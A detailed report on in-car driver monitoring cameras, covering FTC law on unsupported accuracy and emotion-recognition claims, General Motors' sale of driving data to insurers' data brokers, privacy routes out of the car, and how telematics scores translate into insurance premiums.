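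A company must also have a reasonable basis, known as substantiation, for a factual claim before making it. A supplier that advertises first and tests later breaks this rule even if the tests turn out well. The amount of evidence required depends on the claim. An advertisement that promises 95% accuracy implies that someone measured it, and a safety claim generally needs sound scientific evidence. Companies have more leeway with vague praise, such as a promise of a more enjoyable journey, because reasonable people do not take it as a statement of fact.

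Businesses count as customers under Section 5, so it covers claims made by companies such as Smart Eye, which sell mainly to carmakers. The FTC considers how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand a claim, so a carmaker's engineers, who can run their own trials, may be harder to mislead than a family in a showroom. A carmaker that repeats a supplier's claim in its own brochure also needs a reasonable basis for that claim.

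According to PPC Land, established case law says a company cannot make up for a misleading headline by putting the correct facts lower down. Kia's manual usefully warns owners that its camera may not work properly if the driver wears an eye patch, but many people first open the manual after buying the car. If a brochure promised reliable monitoring for every driver, that warning would probably come too late to correct the claim.

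### Three claims under the test

"Detects eyelid closure" is the easiest of the three claims to support. A supplier can film a varied group of drivers, have people mark the eyelids by hand and compare their marks with the software's. But if every participant's eyelids opened by at least 6 millimetres, the lower limit of Euro NCAP's tested range, the evidence does not cover drivers with a more severe droop. Reasonable customers probably don't expect a camera to work for everyone, so not disclosing this limit may not be deceptive. A supplier that advertises monitoring "for every face", however, has made an express promise and needs evidence from people with unusual faces.

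"Detects drowsiness" is a claim about the driver's condition. A reasonable customer would probably expect the system to notice most drowsiness without sounding constantly. Approval under the EU rules isn't enough to support that, because the rules set a low pass mark and don't limit false alarms. The carmaker could truthfully say that the car meets the EU requirement. To say more, it would need to test the production system on people outside its training data, use a measure of drowsiness that doesn't depend on the eyelids, and count both missed episodes and false alarms. The claim is plainly material, since a tired person might keep driving because they trust the car to warn them.

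The claim that a system "knows how the driver feels" is the hardest to support. A supplier would have to compare the software's output with drivers' own reports, preferably in traffic. A high score against onlookers' labels would not be enough. Most of the faces analysed in the simulator study by Van Elburg and colleagues showed no reaction, which is discouraging. A supplier could reduce its legal risk by promising only to recognise smiles and frowns, which software often can do, but carmakers might pay less for that.

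A claim can be unlawful because the company has no study to support it. The FTC would have to prove only that the company lacked a reasonable basis for saying that its software reads emotions, not that software can never do so. This makes the scientific dispute less of an obstacle to enforcement. A supplier could cite Cowen and others who find rich information in facial expressions, but it would still have to connect that research to the labels its own product gives to individual drivers.

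The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any in-car emotion recognition product. Its case against General Motors was about driving data. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, lists four recent FTC cases about the performance of AI products: DoNotPay (a "robot lawyer"), IntelliVision (face recognition), Evolv Technologies (security scanners) and Workado (a detector of AI-written text).

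According to the FTC, Workado advertised 98% accuracy for its detector, but the detector was right only 53% of the time in independent tests on general text. Ngxande and colleagues saw a similar drop when they tested drowsiness networks on new faces instead of familiar images. A supplier that advertised its accuracy on familiar images and ignored the figure for new faces would be taking a similar legal risk.

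### Complaints to the FTC, and complaints by it

An FTC complaint against a company is a formal accusation. The commissioners vote to issue it when they have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, and many companies settle at that point by accepting an order. An advocacy group that files a complaint with the FTC is only asking the agency to investigate, and the FTC can decline. A comment on a proposed rule argues for what the law should require from a whole industry, and it does not start a case even if it accuses particular companies of deception.

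The best-known outside complaint about face analysis concerned job interviews. In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, asked the FTC to investigate HireVue, which sold employers software that scored recorded interviews partly from applicants' facial movements. EPIC argued that HireVue deceived people by denying that it used face recognition, and that scoring applicants with secret, unproven algorithms was unfair.

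HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, saying that this added little to what it learned from their speech. It continued to assess interviews by other means. The FTC announced no case against the company, so the complaint did not settle whether HireVue had broken the law. How much the complaint influenced HireVue's decision is also unclear, because the company was facing public criticism and had a technical reason to drop the feature.

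HireVue sold its software to employers, who used it to score job applicants. Lorry drivers are in a similar position to those applicants when their employer buys the camera. A supplier might describe its product accurately to the fleet owner, who would have no complaint, but the product could still misread one of the drivers.

In August 2022, the FTC asked for views on possible rules for commercial surveillance and data security, an early step in rulemaking that precedes any proposed text. Dincer and Crawford replied that November in a comment from the Knowing Machines Research Project. They asked the agency to forbid or limit commercial emotion recognition tools that lack scientific support and harm consumers. The FTC has not adopted such a rule.

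They argue that it is deceptive for companies to claim to detect inner feelings without adequate evidence. Their appendix collects examples of marketing, including some that relied on Paul Ekman's work. Ekman told an interviewer that companies were "making claims for things there is no evidence for". His criticism is damaging to companies that cite him, but it doesn't replace testing each product.

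Dincer and Crawford also argue that the tools are unfair, which is a separate violation of Section 5. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. Unfairness does not require proof that the company said anything misleading, so the test can apply to a carmaker that analyses drivers' emotions without advertising it.

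Ruth's case depends largely on how the camera's output is used. A false chime is annoying but probably not a substantial injury, and the alarm's safety benefits count in its favour. An extra $150 a year is a financial loss, and a small loss can count as substantial when it affects many people. If her bill doesn't mention the camera, she cannot reasonably avoid the loss by switching the camera off or buying another car. An emotion label would be harder to defend than a drowsiness warning, because no study has yet shown that the label prevents crashes.

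Dincer and Crawford's disability argument is largely that people with disabilities and people of colour will suffer more of these injuries, because the software was built around other faces. Evidence on facial palsy supports the point about disability for general face analysis, but no one has documented a disabled driver who lost money because of an emotion label. That missing evidence matters more to an unfairness case, which needs actual or likely injury, than to a deception case, which needs only a misleading claim on a material point.

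A ban on the technology could also deprive some disabled people of a useful tool. Microsoft's app for people with impaired vision describes the faces around them, and a user may want to know that someone is smiling even if that doesn't prove the person is happy. A rule against claims about feelings, or against particular uses such as pricing, would restrict such tools less than a ban on the software.

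In a settlement announced in December 2023, the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The agency alleged that Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm to consumers. By the same logic, a business that relied on a cabin camera to judge drivers could face a case even if it had not built or advertised the software.

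### What an FTC order can require

The closest case to a driver monitoring supplier's situation is the FTC's case against IntelliVision, a Californian company whose face recognition software went into another firm's home security products. The FTC announced a proposed settlement in December 2024. It alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claims that its software was among the most accurate on the market and performed with "zero gender or racial bias". It also disputed the company's claim that a photograph or video could not fool the system.

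The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision, which said it had trained its software on millions of faces, had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of them. Altered copies of one face add little information about how the software will handle a different one. Nobody has accused Smart Eye of misstating its figures, but its 12 million videos could also come from far fewer than 12 million people.

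The proposed order would bar IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or how well it works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company could claim accuracy or freedom from bias only if it had competent and reliable testing to support the claim. It could also comply by deleting the claims without improving the software. The FTC's summary describes no requirement to publish or correct its error rates.

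The list of comparisons does not include disability, but the general ban on misrepresenting accuracy would still cover an unsupported claim that the software works for everybody. Once such an order is final, each violation can bring a penalty of up to $51,744. Because the penalty applies only after the order, it deters a second misleading claim more than the first.

In August 2026, the FTC finalised orders concerning "Active Listening", a service marketed by the American media company Cox Media Group. Cox had told advertisers that it could target people using conversations picked up by phones and other smart devices. Advertisers, like carmakers, are business customers, and both Active Listening and emotion recognition are marketed as giving access to something people consider private. A seller can deceive its customers by exaggerating how closely a product monitors people, because they pay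 for a capability they do not get.

### The 2026 proposal on "suppressing accuracy"

The FTC's newest policy on AI, its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was published as a proposal on 7 July and covers companies that market AI systems. Most discussion of it concerns chatbots. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump had told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

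The FTC's proposed policy statement assumes that customers expect an AI system to give the most accurate and useful answer it can, because companies market their systems that way. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company may therefore deceive customers if it deliberately steers the outputs towards another goal without telling them. The FTC's examples include ideological goals, public pressure and avoiding liability under state law. The company's motive makes no difference, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. Errors caused by the limits of the technology generally fall outside the proposal.

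A customer who asks for a system's best estimate could reasonably feel cheated if the company has secretly altered it for another purpose. PPC Land reports that the proposal cites a figure of more than 90% for users who do not check AI answers further. The proposal also allows a company to pursue goals other than accuracy if it says so clearly, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

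The dispute is mainly about discrimination law. In the proposal, the FTC argues that a state law against algorithmic discrimination, such as Colorado's AI law, could push companies to distort accurate results to make them more even across groups. It concludes that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict. Colorado replaced its original law in May 2026, with the new version due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The FTC acknowledged the changes but wrote that the new law "poses many of the same concerns".

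No court has tested this argument, and the proposal's exception for disclosure seems to weaken it. A company that can avoid deceiving customers by telling them it adjusts its results can usually obey both the state law and Section 5. The conflict would be unavoidable only if the state law required the company to keep the adjustment secret.

In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They objected that the FTC cites no customer whom a company deceived by trying to comply with civil rights or AI law. They also disputed that people trust AI as much as the FTC assumes, and complained that nobody can tell when a goal becomes "unexpected". The lack of examples weakens a policy meant to guide enforcement, although in a real case the deception test would require the FTC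 to show only that deception was likely.

The Lawyers' Committee gives the example of a tenant screening system that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants in similar circumstances. It argues that, under the FTC's theory, a company that tried to fix the system could be accused of deception. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) argues that removing bias makes AI systems more accurate. NCLC describes the proposal as an attack on any attempt to remove bias. The proposal's focus is narrower, on undisclosed steering, but a cautious company might read it as NCLC does.

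Some of the criticism came from industry. Beaudet, writing for the trade group The Digital Chamber, argued that developers have to fine-tune face recognition to make it work equally well on Black and white faces. Among digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) objected on grounds of free speech, vagueness and the FTC's authority, and EPIC (2026) rejected the idea that complying with a state AI law could be deceptive.

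The commissioners voted 2 to 0 to release the proposal for comment (FTC, 2026), and the comment period closed on 31 July. No final version appears to have been published by early December 2026. A final policy statement would set out how the FTC intends to use existing law, but would not create new legal duties.

### What the proposal could mean for correcting bias

Personal calibration should be safe under the proposal. In the earlier example of a driver with ptosis, lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.11 let the software tell open eyes from closed ones. The driver wants to know when they are getting drowsy, and the new threshold serves that purpose better. A supplier that made this change would have improved accuracy by any sensible definition, whether it wanted to help disabled drivers or reduce complaints.

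Other corrections involve a trade-off. For example, a driver whom the software often misreads might be drowsy in 10 of 1,000 stretches of driving. The alarm might detect 90% of the drowsy stretches and go off falsely in 10% of the others. If the supplier makes the alarm less sensitive for drivers like this, to bring their false alarm rate down to the 2% that other drivers have, it might detect only 60% of the drowsy stretches.

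| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy stretches missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 99 | 20 |
| Total errors | 100 | 24 |
| Stretches classified correctly | 90.0% | 97.6% |

Overall accuracy rises, but the driver loses three of the nine accurate warnings. Someone who counts total errors would call this an improvement, but someone who cares most about sleeping drivers could say the supplier had suppressed accurate warnings to make the groups look equal. The proposal refers only to accuracy in general, which doesn't settle which measure matters. The supplier would be safest explaining the change to carmakers and drivers, who have good reason to want to know about it.

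Emotion labels raise a harder problem, because the labels used as ground truth may be biased. Suppose that 100 photographs show Black drivers who are not angry, and that the people labelling them see anger in 20. A network that copies the labels scores 100% on the test but is wrong about 20 drivers. A corrected network that recognises all 100 as not angry scores only 80%, so the test would make the correction look like a loss of accuracy.

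The FTC is concerned with companies that override correct answers, so on a fair reading the proposal would not cover this correction. But the supplier would have to show that the original labels were wrong, and for that it would need the drivers' own reports of how they felt. It would need the same evidence to support a claim that its software detects how drivers feel.

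## How data about drivers leaves the car, and what privacy is lost

Once a car sends out a drowsiness alert, other people can store, sell and act on it. In the best-documented case of this kind, General Motors (GM) sold records of its customers' driving to companies that supplied insurers. Those records came from data on speed, seat belt use and location, not from a camera.

### Five routes

| Route | What leaves the car | Who can see it |
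|---|---|---|
| Analysis inside the car | Nothing, if the car neither stores nor sends the results | The people in the car |
| Upload to the carmaker | A short clip, an event flag or a score | The carmaker's staff and contractors |
| Fleet dashcam | Clips and event flags, often with a score for each driver | The employer and the camera's supplier |
| Phone app | Location, speed and use of the phone, normally without video | The app's developer, an analytics company, an insurer |
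| Sale through a data broker | Event records tied to a named person, or a rating based on them | The broker and the insurers that buy from it |

Video shows the driver, the passengers and whatever is on the seats. Facial measurements, such as how far each eye is open in each frame, could reveal a drooping eyelid even though they contain no recognisable picture. An event flag records only the type of event and its time.

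Sending less data from the car is usually better for privacy, but it makes mistakes harder to dispute. A clip of Ruth would show that she was awake, which a flag would not. If only a score were sent, she would not even know which journey to question.

Carmakers can combine these routes. Tesla's owner's manuals, for example, state that cabin footage stays in the car unless the owner turns on data sharing, in which case the car may send Tesla short clips after a serious event such as a collision. With a fleet dashcam, the employer usually decides whether footage is shared, and the driver may never see the clip a manager is judging.

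A phone app can collect driving data without using the car's systems, because the phone's own sensors detect speed and braking. Many drivers knowingly install an insurer's app in return for a possible discount. The cases against GM and the insurer Allstate concern people who say they made no such choice.

### How General Motors sold driving records

Smart Driver was a feature of OnStar, GM's connected-car service, which can summon help after a crash. GM presented Smart Driver as a way for people to improve their driving, with badges and feedback on each trip. The FTC's formal complaint, *In the Matter of General Motors LLC*, describes how GM enrolled people in the feature.

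Buyers went through three screens, usually at the dealership. On the first, they had to accept OnStar's terms or lose services including automatic crash response. The second had a single "accept" button for both Smart Driver and notifications about things like tyre pressure and oil changes, so buyers could not get the notifications without Smart Driver. The third summarised the buyer's choices but listed only the notifications. GM also told dealers to describe Smart Driver as one of several vehicle health notifications.

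Some drivers may not have agreed to the data collection themselves. *GM's $220M Driving Data Deal* (Levine, 2026) reports that a group of states alleges GM paid dealership staff incentives for sign-ups, and that staff often accepted OnStar's terms on customers' behalf. The states also allege that GM's apps listed more than 370,000 people as not enrolled while the company was collecting and selling their data.

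Once Smart Driver was on, the car made a record whenever the driver braked hard, accelerated hard or went over 80 miles per hour. It also recorded seat belt use. Each record included the time, the location and the vehicle identification number (VIN), which is unique to the car. After the trip, the car sent the records to GM.

GM supplied driving data, along with drivers' names and addresses, to the data brokers Verisk, under a 2016 agreement, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, under a 2019 agreement. Both are consumer reporting agencies, which compile reports on individuals for businesses such as insurers. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). LexisNexis received precise locations, including where people parked, but did not use them in its driver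 ratings.

The records didn't show why a driver had braked hard. According to GM's enrolment screen, the car logged a hard-braking event when its speed changed rapidly, "regardless of the cause", so a driver who stopped sharply for a child would get the same entry as one who looked up late from a phone.

A separate GM program collected the locations of up to about nine million vehicles every three seconds. GM licensed this data to Wejo, a British connected-car company, and later to Jacobs, a Texas consulting firm. With GM's approval, both companies passed it to other businesses for purposes such as road planning, choosing shop locations and analysing outdoor advertising. For a time, those businesses could also receive data about which radio station was playing in the car.

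### What happened to drivers' insurance

The brokers' reports typically covered six months of driving. One LexisNexis report had at least 76 entries. The FTC reproduces one of them, for a 23.43-mile trip that ended at 1:24 p.m. on 5 March 2024 and included no hard acceleration, so the report logged uneventful trips as well as bad driving.

Many people discovered these reports only when an insurer told them it had refused or cancelled their cover, or raised their premium. According to the FTC, the insurers gave negative information in the reports as the reason, specifically the driving data that GM had collected. One customer complained to GM, "now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

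One driver, Temeika Clay, had her premium raised by 80% after GM shared records of 603 driving activities (Volvoikar, 2026). The timing suggests a connection, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from GM's data, because insurers also raise premiums for claims, a change of address or higher repair costs. The notices are stronger evidence because in those cases the insurers gave the reports as their reason.

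The New York Times reported on the sales on 11 March 2024. GM ended its agreements with both brokers that month, though it kept sending Smart Driver data to Jacobs until 5 April. It removed Smart Driver from its apps in June.

### The settlements

The FTC alleged that it was unfair to collect and sell precise location and driving data without drivers' clear consent. It also alleged that it was deceptive to present Smart Driver as a self-assessment tool without disclosing that the data would go to consumer reporting agencies for use in insurance.

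GM agreed to a settlement with the FTC in January 2025, and the agency finalised the order a year later without announcing a fine. For five years, GM may not disclose location or driver behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, it must get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from connected vehicles, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. According to the FTC, GM must also let people in the United States request a copy of their data and ask for it to be deleted.

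The FTC objected to the hidden sale of drivers' data, but its ban lets drivers send data to insurers themselves for usage-based insurance. In its reply to public comments, the agency noted that GM owners could still use phone apps and plug-in devices to seek discounts.

California reached its own settlement with GM in May 2026, subject to court approval. GM agreed to pay $12.75 million in civil penalties, stop selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and delete the driving data it had kept, except for limited internal uses or where drivers consent. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) puts GM's nationwide revenue from sales to the two brokers at about $20 million. Investigators found no Californians whose premiums had risen because of the sales. State law bars insurers from using this kind of data to set rates, and insurers had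 not ordered reports on California drivers.

The investigation also showed that a company's own assurances can be unreliable. California's privacy agency asked GM in late 2023 how it used and disclosed driving data. The California Attorney General alleges that GM mentioned recipients such as emergency responders but left out Verisk and LexisNexis. Customers could opt out of data sales on GM's website, but opting out didn't change what the two brokers received. GM's internal rules required a written assessment of privacy risks, but the company could not find one from the time that covered these sales.

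In the largest settlement, on 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia without admitting liability. By one state's count, the practices affected 10.28 million Americans. On that figure, GM earned about $2 per driver from the two brokers and will pay the states about $21 per driver. The settlement sets aside none of the money for drivers, who have a separate class action pending in federal court in Atlanta, as Levine explains.

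Texas sued GM in August 2024, accusing it of unlawfully selling the data of more than 1.5 million Texans, according to the Texas Attorney General. Bloomberg Law's *GM Escapes Pre-Bankruptcy Claims in Texas Data-Selling Lawsuit* (2025) reports that a bankruptcy judge ruled in October 2025 that the state could not hold today's GM liable for violations by the company that went bankrupt in 2009. The ruling did not address whether GM sold the data. No later ruling or separate settlement in the Texas case appears to have been published by early December 2026.

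### Allstate, Arity and the phone in the driver's pocket

In January 2025, Texas sued Allstate and its data analytics subsidiary, Arity. The state alleges that Arity paid developers millions of dollars to include its tracking software in apps such as Life360, which shares users' locations, and Fuel Rewards, which offers petrol discounts. Arity allegedly chose apps that already used location so that people would be less likely to notice the tracking. According to WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025), the state says that the software took readings at least every 15 seconds and that the resulting database covered more than 45 million Americans.

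The courts have not decided whether these allegations are true. A Texas judge ruled in April 2025 that the state's courts had no jurisdiction over Allstate or Arity, because neither was based in Texas or had enough presence there. Texas appealed. At a hearing in May 2026, the appeals judges seemed divided over Arity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). The court does not appear to have published a decision by early December.

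A class action in Illinois against Allstate and Arity has gone further. In March 2026, a federal judge dismissed some claims but let others go ahead, including those under wiretapping, credit reporting and consumer protection laws (National Law Review, 2026). The judge also agreed with the companies that the drivers had not stated what they paid before and after the alleged use of their data, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can't delete class action over alleged secret app tracking*. This case has therefore produced less evidence of higher premiums than the GM investigation.

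Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Narrows Privacy Case Over Driver Data Collection* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the software had no reliable way to tell whether the phone's owner was driving. If they are right, someone in the back of a taxi could get a worse driving score because the taxi driver braked hard.

### Whether facial data has reached an insurer

These cases all concern driving and location data, sometimes with related details such as phone use. None shows facial measurements, drowsiness alerts or emotion labels reaching an insurer.

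The nearest thing to an exception is GM's enrolment screen, which listed "driver attention" among the kinds of driving behaviour the company would use. Some GM cars have a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road during hands-free driving, but the FTC does not explain where the attention data came from or list it among the data GM sold. The FTC's list of data sold to LexisNexis is incomplete, so such a sale is possible, but there is no evidence of one in the complaint.

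The GM case does establish that the rest of the route exists. GM disputes liability, but the contracts and the brokers' reports leave little doubt that it sold the records. It collected events from individual cars, attached names to them and passed them to brokers whose products insurers used. A cabin camera's output would fit this system easily, because a drowsiness alert is also an event with a time, a place and a VIN.

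Commercial and legal obstacles might still keep it out. Insurers would want evidence that the alerts predict claims, and carmakers have good reason to hesitate after these settlements. However, the FTC's ban and GM's other commitments bind only GM.

A carmaker can also sell driving data directly to an insurer, without a broker. One driver alleges in a lawsuit that Toyota shared driving data with the insurer Progressive. In December 2025, a federal judge in Texas paused the case and sent it to arbitration (Shrake, 2025, *EDTX Orders Driver Data Lawsuit Against Toyota, Progressive to Arbitration*). Arbitration is usually private, so the public may never learn what evidence there was.

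The brokers could also attribute driving to the wrong person, because they used the VIN to link events to an individual. If Ruth lent her car to her brother, his hard braking could appear in her report. A camera that recognises faces could prevent this mistake, but it would have to identify everyone who drives the car.

### The harms particular to a cabin camera

Driving data can be very intimate even without images. The FTC describes a GM car whose location records were precise enough to trace its movements around a hospital's parking garage. A cabin camera adds information about the driver's body and about passengers.

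**Inferred emotion or illness.** No published case shows a carmaker passing on emotion labels, so this is a risk rather than a documented practice. Inferred illness is a risk too. In the video study of early Parkinson's disease described earlier, the software wrongly flagged about 22% of healthy people. If similar software screened 1,000 older drivers, 10 of whom had the disease, and detected 78% of those 10, it would flag about 8 people with Parkinson's and 218 without it. More than 96% of the flagged drivers would have a file that wrongly suggested a serious illness.

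**Uploaded data could reveal a disability without the driver's consent.** A car that adapts to a driver with a drooping eyelid has to store a personal threshold, such as the 0.11 in the earlier example. If the car uploads that number with the VIN, anyone who understands it can guess that the driver's eyelid droops. An uncalibrated system could reveal the same thing through hundreds of drowsiness alerts at all hours. There is no documented case of either.

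**Filming of passengers.** Cameras that cover the whole cabin already photograph passengers, for example with the group photo feature in BMW's iX. The owner may have agreed to this, but a child, a friend or a taxi passenger has not. GM's enrolment screen raised the same problem on a smaller scale. It listed the passenger's seat belt among the data GM would use, but the passenger never saw the screen.

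**Staff access to footage.** Staff have shared footage from car cameras, though the best-known examples come from outward-facing cameras. Reuters reported in April 2023, based on interviews with former employees, that Tesla staff had shared recordings from customers' cars in internal chats between 2019 and 2022. The recordings included crashes and a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had told customers that its camera recordings remained anonymous. Staff would be at least as tempted to share cabin footage, which would be harder to make anonymous because it shows faces.

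**Reuse for advertising.** GM's location data went to businesses that analysed outdoor advertising. Cabin camera data could be reused in the same way, although the documented case involves only location. A company that could link a billboard to the expression of a driver passing it would have something new to sell, even if the expression revealed little about the driver's feelings.

**Reuse in claims disputes.** Fleet owners already use video in liability cases, according to the Daimler Truck engineer quoted earlier. A clip can protect a driver by showing that they were watching the road when someone hit them. A list of drowsiness flags is riskier for the driver, because a lawyer could cite it after a crash even though most of the flags may be false alarms. A driver who wants the protection of video could record it and keep the only copy.

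### Keeping the analysis in the car

Suppliers and carmakers argue convincingly that most of these objections do not apply if the software analyses each frame inside the car and deletes it at once, because no footage is left for staff to watch or advertisers to buy. If the car also deletes the alerts, brokers have no record of them to sell. The driver still gets the warning, which is the main safety benefit. EU law broadly requires this approach for the mandatory warnings.

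On-device processing alone does not keep a driver's data private, because the car could still upload every result. It works as a safeguard only if the car deletes images and measurements after analysis and does not transmit the alerts. The car may still need to store a calibration threshold, which the driver should be able to erase.

Even then, Ruth still hears false alarms, and the car may withdraw hands-free driving because it misreads her face. Developers also lose real footage that could help them find such errors. They could recruit and pay disabled volunteers instead.

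An outsider can test the claim in several ways, though each misses something.

The simplest test is to measure how much data the car transmits. If compressed video takes one megabit per second, an hour of it comes to 450 megabytes, which would stand out even if the car encrypted it. Measurements are much smaller. A two-byte number for each eye, sent 30 times a second, comes to about 0.4 megabytes an hour. An alert needs perhaps a hundred bytes and could easily go unnoticed among routine messages about the battery or the tyres. A traffic test can therefore show that the car is not streaming video, but it cannot rule out that the car is sending the short records that would interest an insurer most.

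A researcher could also have a driver set off, say, 20 distraction warnings at recorded times on a closed track. The driver would then request their own data from the carmaker and the brokers. If the warnings turned up, the claim that nothing leaves the car would be false. If they did not, the claim could still be false, because the company might have kept the warnings under an identifier that it did not connect to the driver. It might also have given an incomplete answer, as California alleges GM did to its regulator.

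Engineers can look for hidden storage by removing the camera unit after a drive and reading its memory. To find out what the software can send, they need its code and a map of the car's internal network. In many cars, the warning travels over that network to the dashboard, and the unit with the mobile connection may be able to read it on the way. The system would be much easier to check if the camera's computer could only switch on a light and a chime.

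Independent inspectors with access to the code, the hardware and the company's data contracts could answer most of these questions. They would need to repeat the inspection after software updates, which can change what a car transmits even if the camera stays the same.

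## How a driving score becomes a premium

To set a premium from driving records, an insurer counts events such as hard braking, weights them to produce a driving score, converts the score into a rating factor and multiplies the base premium by that factor. Insurers routinely do this with data on braking, speed and phone use. No insurer appears to do it with data on emotion, but Tesla prices its own car insurance using a score that the car's cabin camera can affect.

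### From events to dollars

Suppose that Ruth and a neighbour drive in exactly the same way. Both average 40 miles an hour, brake hard once every 100 miles and are never drowsy. Their cars give false drowsiness alerts at the rates used earlier, in 2% of five-minute stretches for the neighbour and 10% for Ruth. There are 30 such stretches in 100 miles, so the neighbour gets 0.6 false alerts per 100 miles and Ruth gets 3. An imaginary insurer puts these counts into a formula:

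driving score = 100 − 4 × (hard brakes per 100 miles) − 10 × (alerts per 100 miles)

It applies a factor of 0.85 to scores of 80 or more, 1.15 to scores below 70, and 1.00 to scores in between.

| | Neighbour | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Hard brakes per 100 miles | 1 | 1 |
| False alerts per 100 miles | 0.6 | 3 |
| Driving score | 90 | 66 |
| Rating factor | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Premium on a $1,500 base | $1,275 | $1,725 |

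The false alerts cost Ruth $450 a year. Because this insurer prices in bands, a small software change could change her premium a lot. If the software gave five false alerts for every six it gives now, her score would rise to 71 and her premium would fall by $225.

Some programmes can raise a premium, while others can only lower it. *Your Car Has Been Selling Your Driving Data to Insurers*, an article from the American comparison site MoneyGeek, reports that Allstate, GEICO, Liberty Mutual, Progressive and Travelers reserve the right to raise rates, while American Family, Farmers, Nationwide, State Farm and USAA market their programmes as discount-only. In a discount-only programme, Ruth would pay the $1,500 base and her neighbour would still pay $1,275, so the false alerts would cost her $225. Leaving the programme might not help. APCIA (2025), a trade association for US insurers, told Maryland's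 insurance regulator that drivers who withdraw often lose an enrolment discount.

One misread driver can also raise the price for a whole household. When only some of the drivers on a policy take part, most insurers give the rest a neutral score and average all the scores, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025). If Ruth shared a policy with a partner who scored 90, their simple average would be 78, and the partner would lose the discount too.

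An insurer may also refuse to renew a policy, as happened to some drivers after GM sold their data. Many insurers told the Maryland Insurance Administration that they use telematics only to set prices, not to decide whom to insure. State legislators still considered a bill in 2025 to stop insurers from cancelling or refusing policies because of telematics data, according to the agency's testimony.

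A disputed claim could cost a driver more than a higher premium would. Tesla says it collects information from customers' cars to help settle claims. Suppose another driver hits Ruth, causing $12,000 of damage, and that driver's insurer finds a drowsiness alert from two minutes before the crash. If the insurer persuades a court that Ruth was 30% to blame, she could lose $3,600 of her compensation, equal to eight years of the $450 annual difference in premiums.

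Drivers can correct some errors. Most of the Maryland insurers let policyholders review their trips in an app and report, for example, that they were a passenger, although they often have just a few days to do so. An alert about the driver's face is harder to challenge, because Ruth would have to show that she was awake at a particular moment on an ordinary journey.

### What private-car insurers use now

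The Maryland survey is one of the best public records of what insurers collect. In December 2024, the state's regulator questioned 18 companies that together wrote about 81% of Maryland's private car insurance. Sixteen had telematics programmes, and nine of those used scores from 0 to 100. The programmes collected data such as speed, braking, cornering, time of day, location, seat belt use and phone handling. The regulator's list doesn't mention cabin cameras, gaze, drowsiness or emotion, though it is only a general summary.

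The list does include "distracted driving" but doesn't define it. Insurers can infer distraction from a phone without seeing the driver. Carscoops' *Your Insurer's App May Soon Judge Your Driving From Your Phone* describes apps that record taps, calls and whether the screen was unlocked. An unlocked screen is weak evidence of distraction too, because the driver may not have been looking at it and the phone's owner may not have been driving.

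The same article reports that LexisNexis and the telematics company IMS are offering insurers software that calculates a driving score on the phone. Only the score and some related attributes go to the insurer, which can use them in pricing. By September 2026, the companies had not named an insurer that would launch the software or said which phone behaviours the software scores.

### The camera's indirect route into Tesla's premiums

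A cabin camera can influence one item on the Maryland list, "forced Autopilot disengagements", in which the car switches off its driver-assistance system because the driver has ignored repeated warnings. Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* says the car gives three warnings after it classifies the driver as inattentive or as not applying enough force to the steering wheel. Tesla counts these disengagements in its Safety Score, which helps set the monthly premium for its insurance customers outside California.

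Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is the most capable of these systems. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver has to watch the road. Tesla's owner's manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* says the cabin camera monitors the driver's attentiveness while FSD is on. The camera can therefore trigger warnings that lead to a forced disengagement, which lowers the score and can raise the premium. Tesla does not describe the camera as an insurance input, and the score does not show whether the camera or the steering wheel prompted the warnings.

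Tesla publishes its formula, so the effect is easy to calculate. Tesla's *Safety Score* gives the current version, 3.0, which first estimates the number of collisions per million miles:

predicted collisions = 0.3278 × 1.2590^(hard braking) × 1.1810^(forced disengagement) × five other terms

safety score = 118.83 − 57.44 × predicted collisions

The formula measures hard braking as a percentage of braking time and counts forced disengagement as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The other terms cover aggressive turning, following too closely, late-night driving, speeding and driving without a seat belt. If all of these are zero, the prediction is 0.3278 and the score is 100. One forced disengagement raises the prediction by 18%, to 0.3871, and lowers that day's score to 96.6. An extra 0.7 percentage points of hard braking has about the same effect.

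Tesla averages daily scores over up to 30 days, giving more weight to days with more manual driving. If someone drove the same distance manually every day, one forced disengagement would lower the monthly score by only about 0.1 points.

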